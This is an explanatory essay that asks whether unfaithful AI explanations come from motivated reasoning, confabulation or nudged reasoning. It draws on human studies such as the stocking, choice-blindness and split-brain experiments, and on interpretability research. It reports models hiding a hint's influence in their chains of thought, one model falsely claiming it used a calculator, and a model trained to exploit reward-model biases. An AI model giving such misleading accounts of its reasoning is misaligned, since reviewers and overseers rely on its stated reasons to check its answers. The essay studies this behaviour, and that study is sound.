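# Do False AI Explanations Need a Motive? Motivated Reasoning and Confabulation Compared

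## What counts as an unfaithful explanation, and what counts as a motive

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often give reasons for their answers, but sometimes those reasons are not what produced the answer. Researchers call such explanations unfaithful, and they disagree about why models write them. Some compare this to motivated reasoning, in which a person argues toward a conclusion they are already aiming at. Others compare it to confabulation, in which a person who cannot see the real cause of something they did offers a plausible one in good faith. Under a more recent proposal, the reasoning is real but slightly biased at every step. The disagreement matters to reviewers, the people or models that must accept or reject an AI's answer, because they often have little to go on besides the stated reasons.

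### What a chain of thought is

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new tokens one at a time. It learns to do this by predicting the next token across an enormous body of human writing. Its developers then train it further by rewarding the replies they prefer. No programmer writes the rules it learns, and they are hard to work out afterwards. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to trace the internal steps of one commercial model and got a satisfying picture for about a quarter of the prompts they gave it.

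A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model writes before its final answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, give the example of finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical chain notes that one side is missing, uses Pythagoras' theorem to find its length (25 + 144 = 169, so 13 cm), and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Writing out the steps often improves the answer because the model predicts each step from the text so far, so once it has written "13", it can use that number in the sum. Developers of reasoning models reward correct final answers, and the models learn to write long chains before giving them.

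Suppose instead that the model answers "30 cm" at once, and the user then asks how it got there. The reply may mention Pythagoras in the same words, but it now comes after the answer. In the notation of *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025), a model using chain of thought first produces a chain *c* from the question *x*, then an answer *y* from *x* and *c*. An explanation requested afterwards comes from *x* and *y*, so it cannot have helped to produce *y*. The chain *c* may or may not have helped, and one crude check is to replace all of it with three dots and see whether the answer changes.

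### False reasons and missing reasons

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the usual definition of a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. If that assumption is wrong, a convincing explanation is worse than an unconvincing one. The judge cannot check the assumption by reading carefully, because anyone who could tell that way whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

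Barez and colleagues' definition requires the steps to be sound reasoning as well as accurate, so a model that correctly reported its own bad argument would fail their standard but pass the older one. The older standard suits a question about motives better, because that question concerns whether the stated reasons are the real ones, good or bad.

An explanation can be unfaithful because it gives a false reason. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a problem that required the cosine of 23,423. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one. The researchers found no trace of a real calculation inside the model, though they could not rule out one that their method missed. An explanation can also omit a real reason. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a research post, gives the example of résumé screening, where a candidate's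 gender and ethnicity can shift a model's verdict without appearing in its chain of thought, even though everything in the chain may have played a part. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a taxonomy of AI deception, lists a third failing, in which a valid-sounding argument emphasizes the considerations that support its conclusion and downplays the rest.

Researchers disagree about how much an omission counts against an explanation. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that human explanations leave out causes all the time, and nobody expects a complete list. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought has to compress a computation spread across a whole network into a few sentences, so a missing cause may show only that the explanation is incomplete. This seems right for minor influences. It is less reassuring when the missing cause decided the answer, because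 a reader who relies on the chain will predict the wrong answer when that cause is absent.

### The hint test

Researchers rarely know what produced a model's answer, which makes faithfulness hard to measure. The hint test addresses this by introducing a known cause. The experimenter asks the same question with and without a clue to one answer, then checks whether the clue changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam, then checking whether the student's written working mentions the note.

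Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, show the procedure on a question from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash? Two of the four options are Mississippian (A) and Hohokam (B). The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview correctly answers A. When the researchers add, before the question, that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, the model answers B instead.

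Only such switches count, where M(prompt) = A and M(prompt + hint) = B. The next step is to read the chain of thought that came with the switched answer. Chua and Evans print two versions. In one, the model writes that Mississippian seems the best fit but that the professor chose Hohokam, says it will respect the professor's choice, and answers B. In the other, it writes that the Hohokam are associated with the temple mounds and were known for their maize and squash, and answers B without mentioning the professor. A second language model judges whether each chain admits the hint's influence. Repeating the professor's sentence is not enough, because the chain has to suggest that the model would otherwise have chosen differently.

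The silent version plainly omits a cause, but it is harder to tell whether it also gives a false reason. The model may have already settled on B, with the remark about temple mounds playing no part in the choice. Or the hint may have made the model more likely to write that the Hohokam built the mounds, and that sentence may then have led it to B. In that case the stated step did help produce the answer, although the professor's hint influenced that step. The test alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, and much of the dispute about motives depends on which is correct.

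The hint test has other limits. Models change their answers 1% to 5% of the time because of randomness or small changes in wording, compared with roughly 10% to 30% when Chua and Evans gave reasoning models a hint, so the hint probably didn't cause a few of the counted switches. Whether a model mentions the hint can also vary between attempts. Zaman and Srivastava sampled many chains of thought for the same question and found that, for one small model, the chance that at least one of sixteen mentioned the professor was close to 90%. Extra attempts made little difference when hints were hidden in formatting or metadata. Zaman and Srivastava take the professor result as a sign of incompleteness, which is fair, but a user normally sees only one chain. Acknowledgment rates also differ widely between models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested twelve open-weight models and found that they acknowledged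 the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of switched answers.

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2023 study of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by Miles Turpin, Julian Michael, Ethan Perez and Sam Bowman. In one version, they began the prompt with solved examples whose options were reordered so that the correct answer was always (A). They then checked whether the model favored (A) on a new question and what it wrote in support. Turpin reports in a companion post, *Unfaithful explanations in chain of thought prompting*, that accuracy fell by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks, when the pattern pointed to wrong answers. The models' chains of thought supported the wrong answers, often persuasively, for instance by exploiting an ambiguity in the question. In some settings, the models were more susceptible to the bias when they used a chain of thought than when they answered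 directly.

Turpin's post attributes a model's answer to both the explanation and whatever made the model write it, and notes that readers see only the explanation. It says that models "confabulate" plausible explanations. Further down, Turpin worries about models steering their reasoning to justify a desired result, which is closer to motivated reasoning. Three years later, *Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) calls it "an instance of motivated reasoning" when a model switches its answer and its chain of thought doesn't mention what caused the switch. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so choosing between "confabulation" and "motivated reasoning" needs further argument.

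### Rationalization, motivated reasoning, confabulation and lying

A manager hires one of two candidates and says he chose her for her experience. If he actually chose her because her interview came last, and never noticed that the order affected him, he is confabulating. He gives a false explanation without intending to deceive, because he lacks access to the real cause. If instead he hoped from the start to hire her because she went to his old school, and so read her thin CV generously and her rival's harshly, he is engaging in motivated reasoning, since the conclusion he wanted influenced how he weighed the evidence.

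In both cases he is rationalizing, which means giving good-sounding reasons for a conclusion he reached in another way. The term applies whether or not he had a motive. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a collection of chains of thought labelled for faithfulness, uses "post-hoc reasoning" more narrowly, for steps that a model builds backwards to justify a predetermined answer. Researchers can test whether the answer came first. If they can predict a model's final answer from its internal activity before it writes any reasoning, they call this early commitment.

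Confabulation also has a medical sense, in which patients with damaged memories fill the gaps with events they sincerely believe happened. *Stranger than fiction* (2017) describes the milder, everyday kind, in which people know what they chose but explain the choice without enough evidence about what caused it.

Lying is different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that they believe it. If the manager knows the old school decided the matter and says "experience" to fool his colleagues, he is lying. If he has talked himself into believing it, he is not lying, even though it is false. Under this definition nobody can lie by leaving something out, although some philosophers count withholding information with intent to deceive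 as lying. So a model that never mentions the professor has not lied in the traditional sense, and whether it has deceived anyone depends on whether it has anything like an intention.

### Three senses of motive

The manager's hope is a felt desire, which is a motive in the ordinary sense. A represented goal is an internal state that stands for a target conclusion and steers the reasoning toward it, with or without any feeling. Training pressure means that rewards in training favoured some kinds of explanation, whether or not the trained model represents any goal.

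One model gave an answer that came from training pressure and mostly not from a goal it represented. Researchers had deliberately trained the model to match the known biases of reward models, which are automatic graders that score a model's replies during training. One such bias favored chocolate in recipes, and the training rewarded it directly. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer and found that the strongest routes ran from ordinary cooking concepts straight to the word, bypassing the model's internal representation of the graders' biases. That representation still played some part, because the answer changed to "vegetables" when they suppressed it.

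The same model also added verses about its own poem to the end of poems, though nobody had directly trained it to. Suppressing the representation cut the chance of an extra verse from about 48% to about 12%, so a represented goal caused much of this behavior, but neither result is evidence of a felt desire.

Training can also affect how models explain their answers. Companies keep their reward models private, so Chua and Evans used GPT-4o as a substitute to grade two replies to a question about the Hohokam. The reply that admitted deferring to a professor scored 0, while the one that left this out scored 9. Across three reasoning models, the unfaithful reply won 63% to 71% of such comparisons, excluding draws. A model trained with a grader like that could learn to leave out the professor from habit, without aiming to hide anything.

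### Three accounts, and where they part

On the confabulation account, the model has no access to what produced its answer, so it gives the kind of plausible reasons that would normally go with that answer. This can happen even if the model has no preferred conclusion.

According to the motivated-reasoning account, a target conclusion, such as the professor's answer, steers what the model writes. Its chain of thought gives more weight to whatever supports that answer and less to everything else.

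The third account, from *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, is that a hint slightly changes the odds of many small choices in the chain of thought. For example, it might raise the chance of a sentence favouring the hinted answer from 5% to 10%. These shifts add up until the model reaches the hinted answer, and the model leaves out the hint because mentioning it would not help solve the problem.

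How these accounts differ depends partly on what counts as a motive. If training pressure counts, a confabulating model may have a motive too, and the contrast with motivated reasoning becomes less clear. Motivated reasoning in models may be only a figure of speech if a motive has to be a felt desire. A motive can also mean a goal that the model represents, which is the easiest sense to look for in experiments, but which sense fits models best is disputed.

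The accounts also differ on whether the speaker has introspective access to the cause. Introspective access is the ability to report one's own internal states directly, without inferring them from behaviour or general knowledge. Confabulation requires that this access be missing, while motivated reasoning can happen with or without it. The hint test complicates the comparison with people because the professor's opinion is in the prompt, where the model can quote it, but the model may lack access to the fact that the opinion changed its answer.

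If a goal steers a model's explanations, changing the model's incentives should change which false reasons it gives. Under simple confabulation, the errors should follow whatever sounds plausible, regardless of who benefits, and if a hint has nudged the reasoning, they should lean in the direction of the hint. Training pressure makes this test less conclusive, because a habit formed by past rewards can keep matching those rewards even when the model has no goal.

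## Human studies in which people give false reasons for their choices

The confabulation account takes its name and much of its evidence from research on people. For about fifty years, psychologists have run studies with the same logic as the hint test. They set up situations in which they know what influenced a person's choice and the person apparently does not, then ask for reasons. People rarely say "I don't know". They give sensible answers that are often wrong. The best-known cases involve shoppers comparing stockings, volunteers defending photographs they had rejected, and patients with a severed connection between the two halves of the brain.

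### Four identical pairs of stockings

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment presented to the public as a consumer survey. The researchers laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 passersby which pair was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When asked whether position could have affected it, virtually everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they had misheard the question or thought the interviewer was mad. The researchers found the effect by accident, after failing to influence people through the smell of the garments.

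Perhaps nobody cited position because it is an odd reason to give. A second experiment tested a more ordinary influence. Students memorized pairs of words, including "ocean-moon", and later had to name a detergent. On average, word pairs like this one doubled the frequency of the related answers, here "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, yet they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

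Nisbett and Wilson also drew on a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together. The cords were too far apart for people to reach one while holding the other. Once people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds of this hint by tying a weight to a cord, swinging it like a pendulum and catching it. Most said the idea had just come to them, although slightly less than a third mentioned the hint when Maier pressed them. Some people had first seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which he knew from other trials didn't help. They all credited this useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. So even the people who named the right hint may only have picked the most plausible cause.

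Nisbett and Wilson's general explanation is that when people say why they did something, they judge which causes would plausibly lead to that kind of behaviour, using theories they share with everyone around them, rather than consulting a memory of the process. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has probably asked himself why people enjoy parties, then quickly checked that nobody he strongly disliked was there. Such an answer will often be correct, but for the same reason that a stranger's guess would be.

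If people use shared theories to explain themselves, outsiders who know only the bare facts should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this prediction. They had women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job and varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials or had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The women rated the applicant on four qualities and said how far each detail had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file guessed how such details would affect their own ratings.

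The women's reports and the observers' guesses correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect agreement. For judgments of intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, the women's reports correlated with the real effects at 0.94 and the observers' guesses at 0.98. For judgments of how likable, sympathetic and flexible the applicant seemed, the women's reports had little relation to the real effects (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is no evidence of introspective access unless it is more accurate than an informed outsider's guess.

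### What the shoppers may have got right

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also conceded that some shoppers might have known that position mattered and denied it to avoid looking silly.

A more serious objection is that position was never the shoppers' reason, even unconsciously. Newell and Shanks (2014) develop this argument, which predates their paper, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. People usually look along a row from left to right, comparing each item with the one before. If a shopper prefers the new pair whenever it is no worse than the last, and all the pairs are identical, she will always end up with the right-most one. She has still been judging quality, so "quality" is an accurate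 report of the basis for her decision. Newell and Shanks compare this to someone who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be strange to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced her. To show that the shoppers were unaware of the real cause, Nisbett and Wilson would have had to ask whether they had compared the pairs in sequence, which they did not do.

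The objection is a good one, but it only partly defends the explanations. A shopper who praises the knit of the last pair is still wrong about the stockings, because the others had the same knit. The objection does change the kind of error, since the shopper's judgment may have been a real step toward the choice. The order of viewing may have biased that judgment, as the professor's hint may have biased the model's remarks about the temple mounds. The stocking study has long been the standard example of confabulation, but it fits the nudged-reasoning account at least as well.

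It is also unclear why none of the shoppers described the rule, if they were using one. A philosopher who raised this question in a commentary on Newell and Shanks suggested that the experiment practically invited confabulation, because shoppers had no good basis for preferring any pair and so any reason they gave was bound to be wrong. People might report their reasons reliably when they have some, and fall back on plausible theories only when they can find none by introspection. More recently, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that sceptics confuse the decision process, which introspection might reveal, with the causes of that process, which it was never supposed to reveal. That distinction may be fair, but it does little to help a listener who wants to know what settled the choice.

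Critics have also attacked the comparison with observers. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, argued that similar answers from participants and observers cannot establish that participants lack access to their own cognitive processes. This seems right, since a participant could remember the answer while an observer guesses it. Newell and Shanks add that in several later studies people predicted their own responses better than observers could.

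Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful of the newer tests, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes to rent, each described in a table of nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, they reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights by fitting mathematical models to the choices, then compared them with the reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a third, which used real films. The researchers also described the homes experiment to 147 decision scientists, who guessed a correlation of 0.44 on average, with only three guessing as high as 0.80.

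Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because around half the participants in the homes studies relied on a single attribute and had only to name it. But the correlations remained high when these participants were excluded, at 0.75 and 0.82. People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes, for instance whether they had counted all the relevant ones equally. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with about 17% expected by chance.

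Morris and colleagues tested whether this was introspection or good guessing by showing each participant's choices to an observer and paying the observer for accuracy. The observers did fairly well, but the participants did better even though they weren't paid for accuracy. Participants' reported weights explained twice as much of the variation in the real weights as the observers' guesses did for homes, and five times as much for films. By Nisbett and Wilson's own standard, this is evidence of introspective access. It is not conclusive, because people may know things about themselves that an observer doesn't, such as that they have always hated small homes. But Morris and colleagues found that experience with the kind of choice made no difference to accuracy, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

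The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to. Morris and colleagues put every relevant consideration in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas Nisbett and Wilson looked for influences that nobody would think of as a reason. People may know quite well how they weighed the considerations in front of them and still miss an outside influence. The hint test is closer to the stocking study in this respect, although a professor's opinion is a much more obvious influence than a stocking's place in a row. Morris and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by using subtle visual cues to change how people choose and then testing whether they can report the change.

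### Swapped photographs

The stocking study leaves some doubt about the shoppers' real reasons. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by secretly switching what participants had chosen. An experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces, and the participant pointed to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed over that photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Most of the time, participants didn't notice, and explained why they had chosen a face they had just turned down. Johansson and colleagues named this choice blindness.

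In a later version of the experiment, reported in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) swapped three photographs for each of 40 participants, 120 swaps in all. Participants spotted 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% when they saw their original choice again a little later. For a further 13%, they said only at the end of the session that something had seemed odd. Even if all of these count as detections, about two-thirds of the swaps went undetected.

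The British Psychological Society's summary of the 2005 experiment reports no differences in emotional engagement, detail or confidence between explanations of real and swapped choices. Some participants cited details absent from the photograph they had originally picked. If people normally explain a choice by remembering what led to it, their explanations of choices they never made should sound different, perhaps vaguer or less sure. *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as the research programme that Nisbett and Wilson's article had never produced. Further linguistic analyses also failed to distinguish the two kinds of explanation.

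At least some of the reasons people gave for swapped photographs cannot have come from the original decision. If nothing distinguishes them from the reasons people gave for their real choices, then those may not have come from the decision either. This inference is not certain, because a true account and an invented one can use the same words. Even so, neither a listener nor an analyst of the transcripts could rely on fluency or confidence to tell the two apart.

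Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards confirmed the effect was real, and that participants had not simply noticed the swap and been afraid to mention it. Trust in the experimenter does affect detection, however. In one later experiment, participants detected many more swaps when the experimenter seemed incompetent or was struggling with a fake computer fault. This may mean that suspicious people look harder, or that they feel freer to complain.

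Participants' trust in the experimenter also allows a more charitable reading of their explanations. Someone who receives a card from an apparently honest experimenter has good grounds for thinking it is the one they chose. If they say they like the woman's smile, they may well be telling the truth about the face in front of them. They are mistaken about which face they chose, and the false explanation follows from that mistake. Preferences can also shift after a swap, so the reasons participants gave for liking the face they had rejected may later become true. When participants in the 2013 study saw the same pairs again, they picked their original choice 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap. After an undetected swap, they did so only 43.8% of the time and usually picked the face they had first rejected.

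Other experiments extended the effect beyond faces. Hall and colleagues (2010) asked people to compare jams and teas, then secretly switched the samples. People detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Johansson's group has also reported choice blindness for moral judgments on heated political issues, and for voting intentions a week before a national election. Indifference is a less plausible explanation for these results than for those involving photographs of strangers.

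A study of pension choices shows that failing to notice a swap is different from defending it. In *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, McLaughlin and Somerville (2013) asked people to divide a hypothetical pension among three to six funds. In two of the five rounds, the experimenters replaced one of the chosen funds before showing people their portfolio and asking them to explain it. The swap was noticed by 24.5% of people when the replacement was a similar fund and by 33.8% when it was much more or less risky. The second figure is probably an underestimate because people who caught the first swap had already left the experiment.

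Among people who noticed nothing, however, only 20% of the explanations implied a significant change of preference, while 62% matched the person's original preferences. Most people described what they had originally wanted and overlooked the fund that didn't fit, rather than justifying the new portfolio. The rate at which people miss a swap therefore overstates how often they invent reasons for a choice they didn't make, at least when only one item in a larger selection has changed.

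### A trace of the original decision

*People confabulate with high confidence* (Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider, 2021) used recordings of brain activity to test one possible explanation of choice blindness, that people have no record of their decision and infer it from what they are shown. Thirty participants looked at a face and a spiral laid over each other and chose which to concentrate on. The two images faded in and out at different moments, so a computer could use signals from electrodes on the scalp to detect which one was getting more attention. The screen then showed the computer's result, except on a quarter of trials, when it showed the opposite on purpose. Participants knew the feedback could be wrong. They then reported which image they had chosen and how confident they were.

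Their reports matched the brain recording 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback, so the false feedback changed only some reports. The stronger the brain signal for one image, the more likely people were to report that image, whatever the feedback. When the signal was weak and unsteady, they tended to follow the feedback. Rebouillat and colleagues conclude that people combine what remains of the decision with outside information, and rely more on the outside information when little of the decision remains.

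After false feedback, high-confidence reports matched the brain recording 46% of the time, compared with 66% for low-confidence reports. People were most confident when they had accepted the false cue.

The computer could misread people, which makes these figures less reliable. In training trials, where the researchers told participants which image to watch, it was right about 78% of the time. If it misread someone and then displayed the opposite of its guess, the "false" feedback was true, and a correct report would have counted as confabulation. Some of the 43% of mismatches after false feedback must be errors of this kind. But these errors cannot explain the gap between 71% and 57%, because the researchers had fixed which trials would be deceptive before the experiment began. Participants also reported only what they had chosen, not why, so the experiment shows that a decision can leave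 a trace but doesn't show whether the reasons for it do.

### The chicken claw and the snow shovel

In split-brain patients, there is a physical reason to think that the speaker doesn't know the cause of the choice, whereas a shopper might have known that the stockings' position in the row mattered, and a volunteer might have remembered the first photograph. Surgeons treated the patients' severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the two hemispheres of the brain. Each hemisphere sees what lies on the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and mainly controls the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. A picture flashed on the left therefore reaches the right hemisphere, which usually can't describe it.

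In the 1970s, the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a teenage split-brain patient known as P.S. They showed a chicken claw to his left hemisphere and, at the same time, a snow scene to his right. They then laid out a set of pictures in full view and asked him to point to the ones that went with what he had seen. His right hand, controlled by his left hemisphere, pointed to a chicken. His left hand pointed to a shovel, which fits the snow. When they asked him why, P.S. said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

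The first half of the answer was correct, but the second half was a guess he stated as fact. His left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, could see that the left hand had picked a shovel but had not seen the snow, so it linked the shovel to the only picture it knew about. Gazzaniga concluded that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that constantly produces explanations for a person's behaviour, including behaviour that began elsewhere in the brain. He argued that the interpreter works in everyone and that the surgery only exposes it.

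The evidence for this broad account is limited. Most of what researchers know about the interpreter comes from a handful of patients, all with long histories of epilepsy that may have altered how their brains were organized. P.S. was unusual even among them, because his right hemisphere could understand words and spell out answers with letters. His remark about the chicken shed shows that a person can produce such an explanation, but a single reply is little evidence of how often people with intact brains do so.

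Researchers have also questioned how completely the operation divides a person. In 2017, Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two patients who could report that something had appeared on either side of their vision and where it was, whether they answered aloud or with either hand. But the patients could not compare pictures shown on opposite sides. Edward de Haan and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020 and found broad agreement that the surgery disrupts the integration of perception and attention, but that some functions, such as the control of action, seem to remain unified. They judged that there was not enough evidence to settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two.

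None of this makes P.S.'s explanation true, but it weakens the idea that one self acts and another, completely cut off from it, makes excuses for it. If some information can cross between the hemispheres after surgery, researchers have to show in each experiment that the speaking hemisphere had no information about the cause, rather than assume it from the anatomy.

### Whether these people had a motive

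In all of these studies, people left out something that influenced their choice and gave a fluent reason instead. They had little to gain by doing so, whether they were shoppers explaining a preference for one pair of stockings or P.S. explaining the choice of a shovel. Nisbett and Wilson deliberately kept most of their experiments away from matters that affected participants' self-esteem, so that participants would have little reason to claim or deny a particular influence. The studies therefore support the confabulation account. People gave false reasons even when they had little at stake, so a false reason is not in itself a sign that someone was arguing toward a conclusion they wanted.

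But the people in these studies may have had motives that are hard to see. The shoppers may have wanted to seem sensible to a stranger. A volunteer holding the wrong photograph may have wanted to appear consistent, or to avoid accusing the experimenter of a mistake. Nisbett and Wilson mention a deeper wish to believe that we know our own minds better than a well-informed outsider does, because it is frightening to think that we don't. Some philosophers go further and argue that human confabulation always serves a desire.

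These wishes differ from the manager's hope of hiring someone from his old school. Wanting to seem sensible gives a shopper a reason to say something, but no reason to favour the knit over the weave or the fourth pair over the first, so it is not enough for motivated reasoning. Wanting to look consistent comes closer to motivated reasoning, because it would push someone to defend whichever photograph they were holding. Yet someone without that wish who believed they had chosen that face would probably say much the same thing.

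Telling these possibilities apart would require an experiment that changes what people stand to gain from an explanation while keeping the hidden cause the same. The stocking study, the photograph swaps and the tests of P.S. did not do this. The same problem applies to language models, which researchers tested for choice blindness alongside human annotators in 2026. A model that defends an answer it never gave could be protecting that answer or just explaining the text in front of it.

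## The case that models confabulate

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 + 59 in one word, and it correctly answered "95". When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9). Schools teach this method, but when the researchers traced what had happened inside the model, they found that it had worked out the answer differently.

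The model had run two calculations side by side, one approximate and one that was exact but covered only the last digit. In the first, a part of the model that responds to adding a number near 57 fed into a part that responds to adding something near 36 to something near 60, which pointed to a sum near 92. In the second, the model detected that one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, and used the single-digit addition table, which it has memorized as many people do, to find that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the nearest number to 92 that ends in 5.

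The explanation was partly right, because the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the traced routes included no carried 1 and no separate sum of the tens. Barez and colleagues treat this as an omission and call the explanation "lossy, not false". That seems generous. If a pupil estimated the rough size of the answer, remembered the last digit and then told the teacher they had carried the 1, they would be describing a method they hadn't used.

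### How the researchers traced the calculation

The basic units inside a language model are hard to interpret because each one usually responds to many unrelated things. To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a stand-in in *Circuit Tracing* that reproduces the work of those units with different ones, called features. Only a small fraction of the features are active at any moment, so people can often tell what each one responds to. The stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. To find out what the features involved in addition do, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which sums activated each feature.

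For a given prompt, they then calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and the final answer. The full diagram is too big to read, so they keep only the features that matter most. The smaller diagram typically has a tenth of the features and still explains about four-fifths of the behaviour that the full one explains.

The diagram describes the stand-in, which might work differently from the model, so the researchers also test the model itself. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completed the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the diagram suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

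The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 is also active in a less obvious setting, when the model predicts the year in some academic citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and the model can get the last digit of that year by adding the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal began. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does real arithmetic in the original model.

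The method has gaps, so the researchers could have missed a carrying step, although the two routes they found would be enough to produce the answer without one. The method shows what information moves from one word to another, but not why the model moved it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding the result takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

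### Why the explanation and the calculation differ

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating the many descriptions of carrying in its training text. It had to develop its own method of adding, because training pushed it toward correct answers without showing it how to compute them internally. If this is right, the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the process that produced the answer. It would use the question, the answer and the model's knowledge of how people do sums to write what a reasonable speaker would say.

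On this account, a model that got 95 by an entirely different method would explain its answer in the same words. A person who had seen only the question and the answer would also give that explanation, much like the outsiders in Nisbett and Wilson's comparison. The account also doesn't require the model to have a motive here. Carrying and the model's own method both lead to 95, so the false explanation doesn't favour one answer over another.

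Barez and colleagues liken models' explanations to those of Nisbett and Wilson's participants and of split-brain patients. They add that the brain runs many processes at once while people experience a single train of thought, and that a chain of thought might similarly be one path through many parallel computations. But they call these comparisons speculative and warn readers against anthropomorphizing language models. They also point out that developers can, deliberately or by accident, train models in ways that separate what they say from what they think, and that people don't normally undergo such training.

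The confabulation account requires only a speaker that explains what another process did and knows about that process from the outside. Caution about comparing brains with language models is sensible, but the account doesn't depend on their being alike.

Parallel computation would make faithful explanation difficult even for a model with some access to its own workings. When asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, find it in the eight times table and compute the division, all at once. A short explanation will usually describe only one of these routes, and removing that route may not change the answer, because another can still produce it. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models, but they expect the mismatch between explanation and computation to persist in larger ones, which share the same basic design.

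Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably not the only model that processes digits separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports evidence that language models use largely independent circuits for the units, tens and hundreds. The researchers altered the units circuit in sums where the change should have carried a 1 into the tens, and concluded that a separate mechanism probably handles carrying. A model that works this way might be partly right to say that it carried the 1. But this explanation would not be evidence of introspective access if the model would have given it however it had done the sum.

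### Models told that they had made the opposite choice

The addition example concerns one model and one question. Wu (2026) ran a much larger test in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapting the choice-blindness experiment first for people who rate AI responses and then for models. Developers train models on such ratings, so it matters whether the ratings are stable.

Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI responses and picked the better one in each pair. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading that identified it as their choice, and asked them to justify choosing it. The workers failed to report 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%, and 39 of the 50 reported none of them. One worker had chosen a response that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by linking it to the planet Venus. The next page showed the other response, which wrongly said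 that Lucifer was a planet. The worker praised this response for accurately describing the planet as the brightest object in the sky after the moon and the sun.

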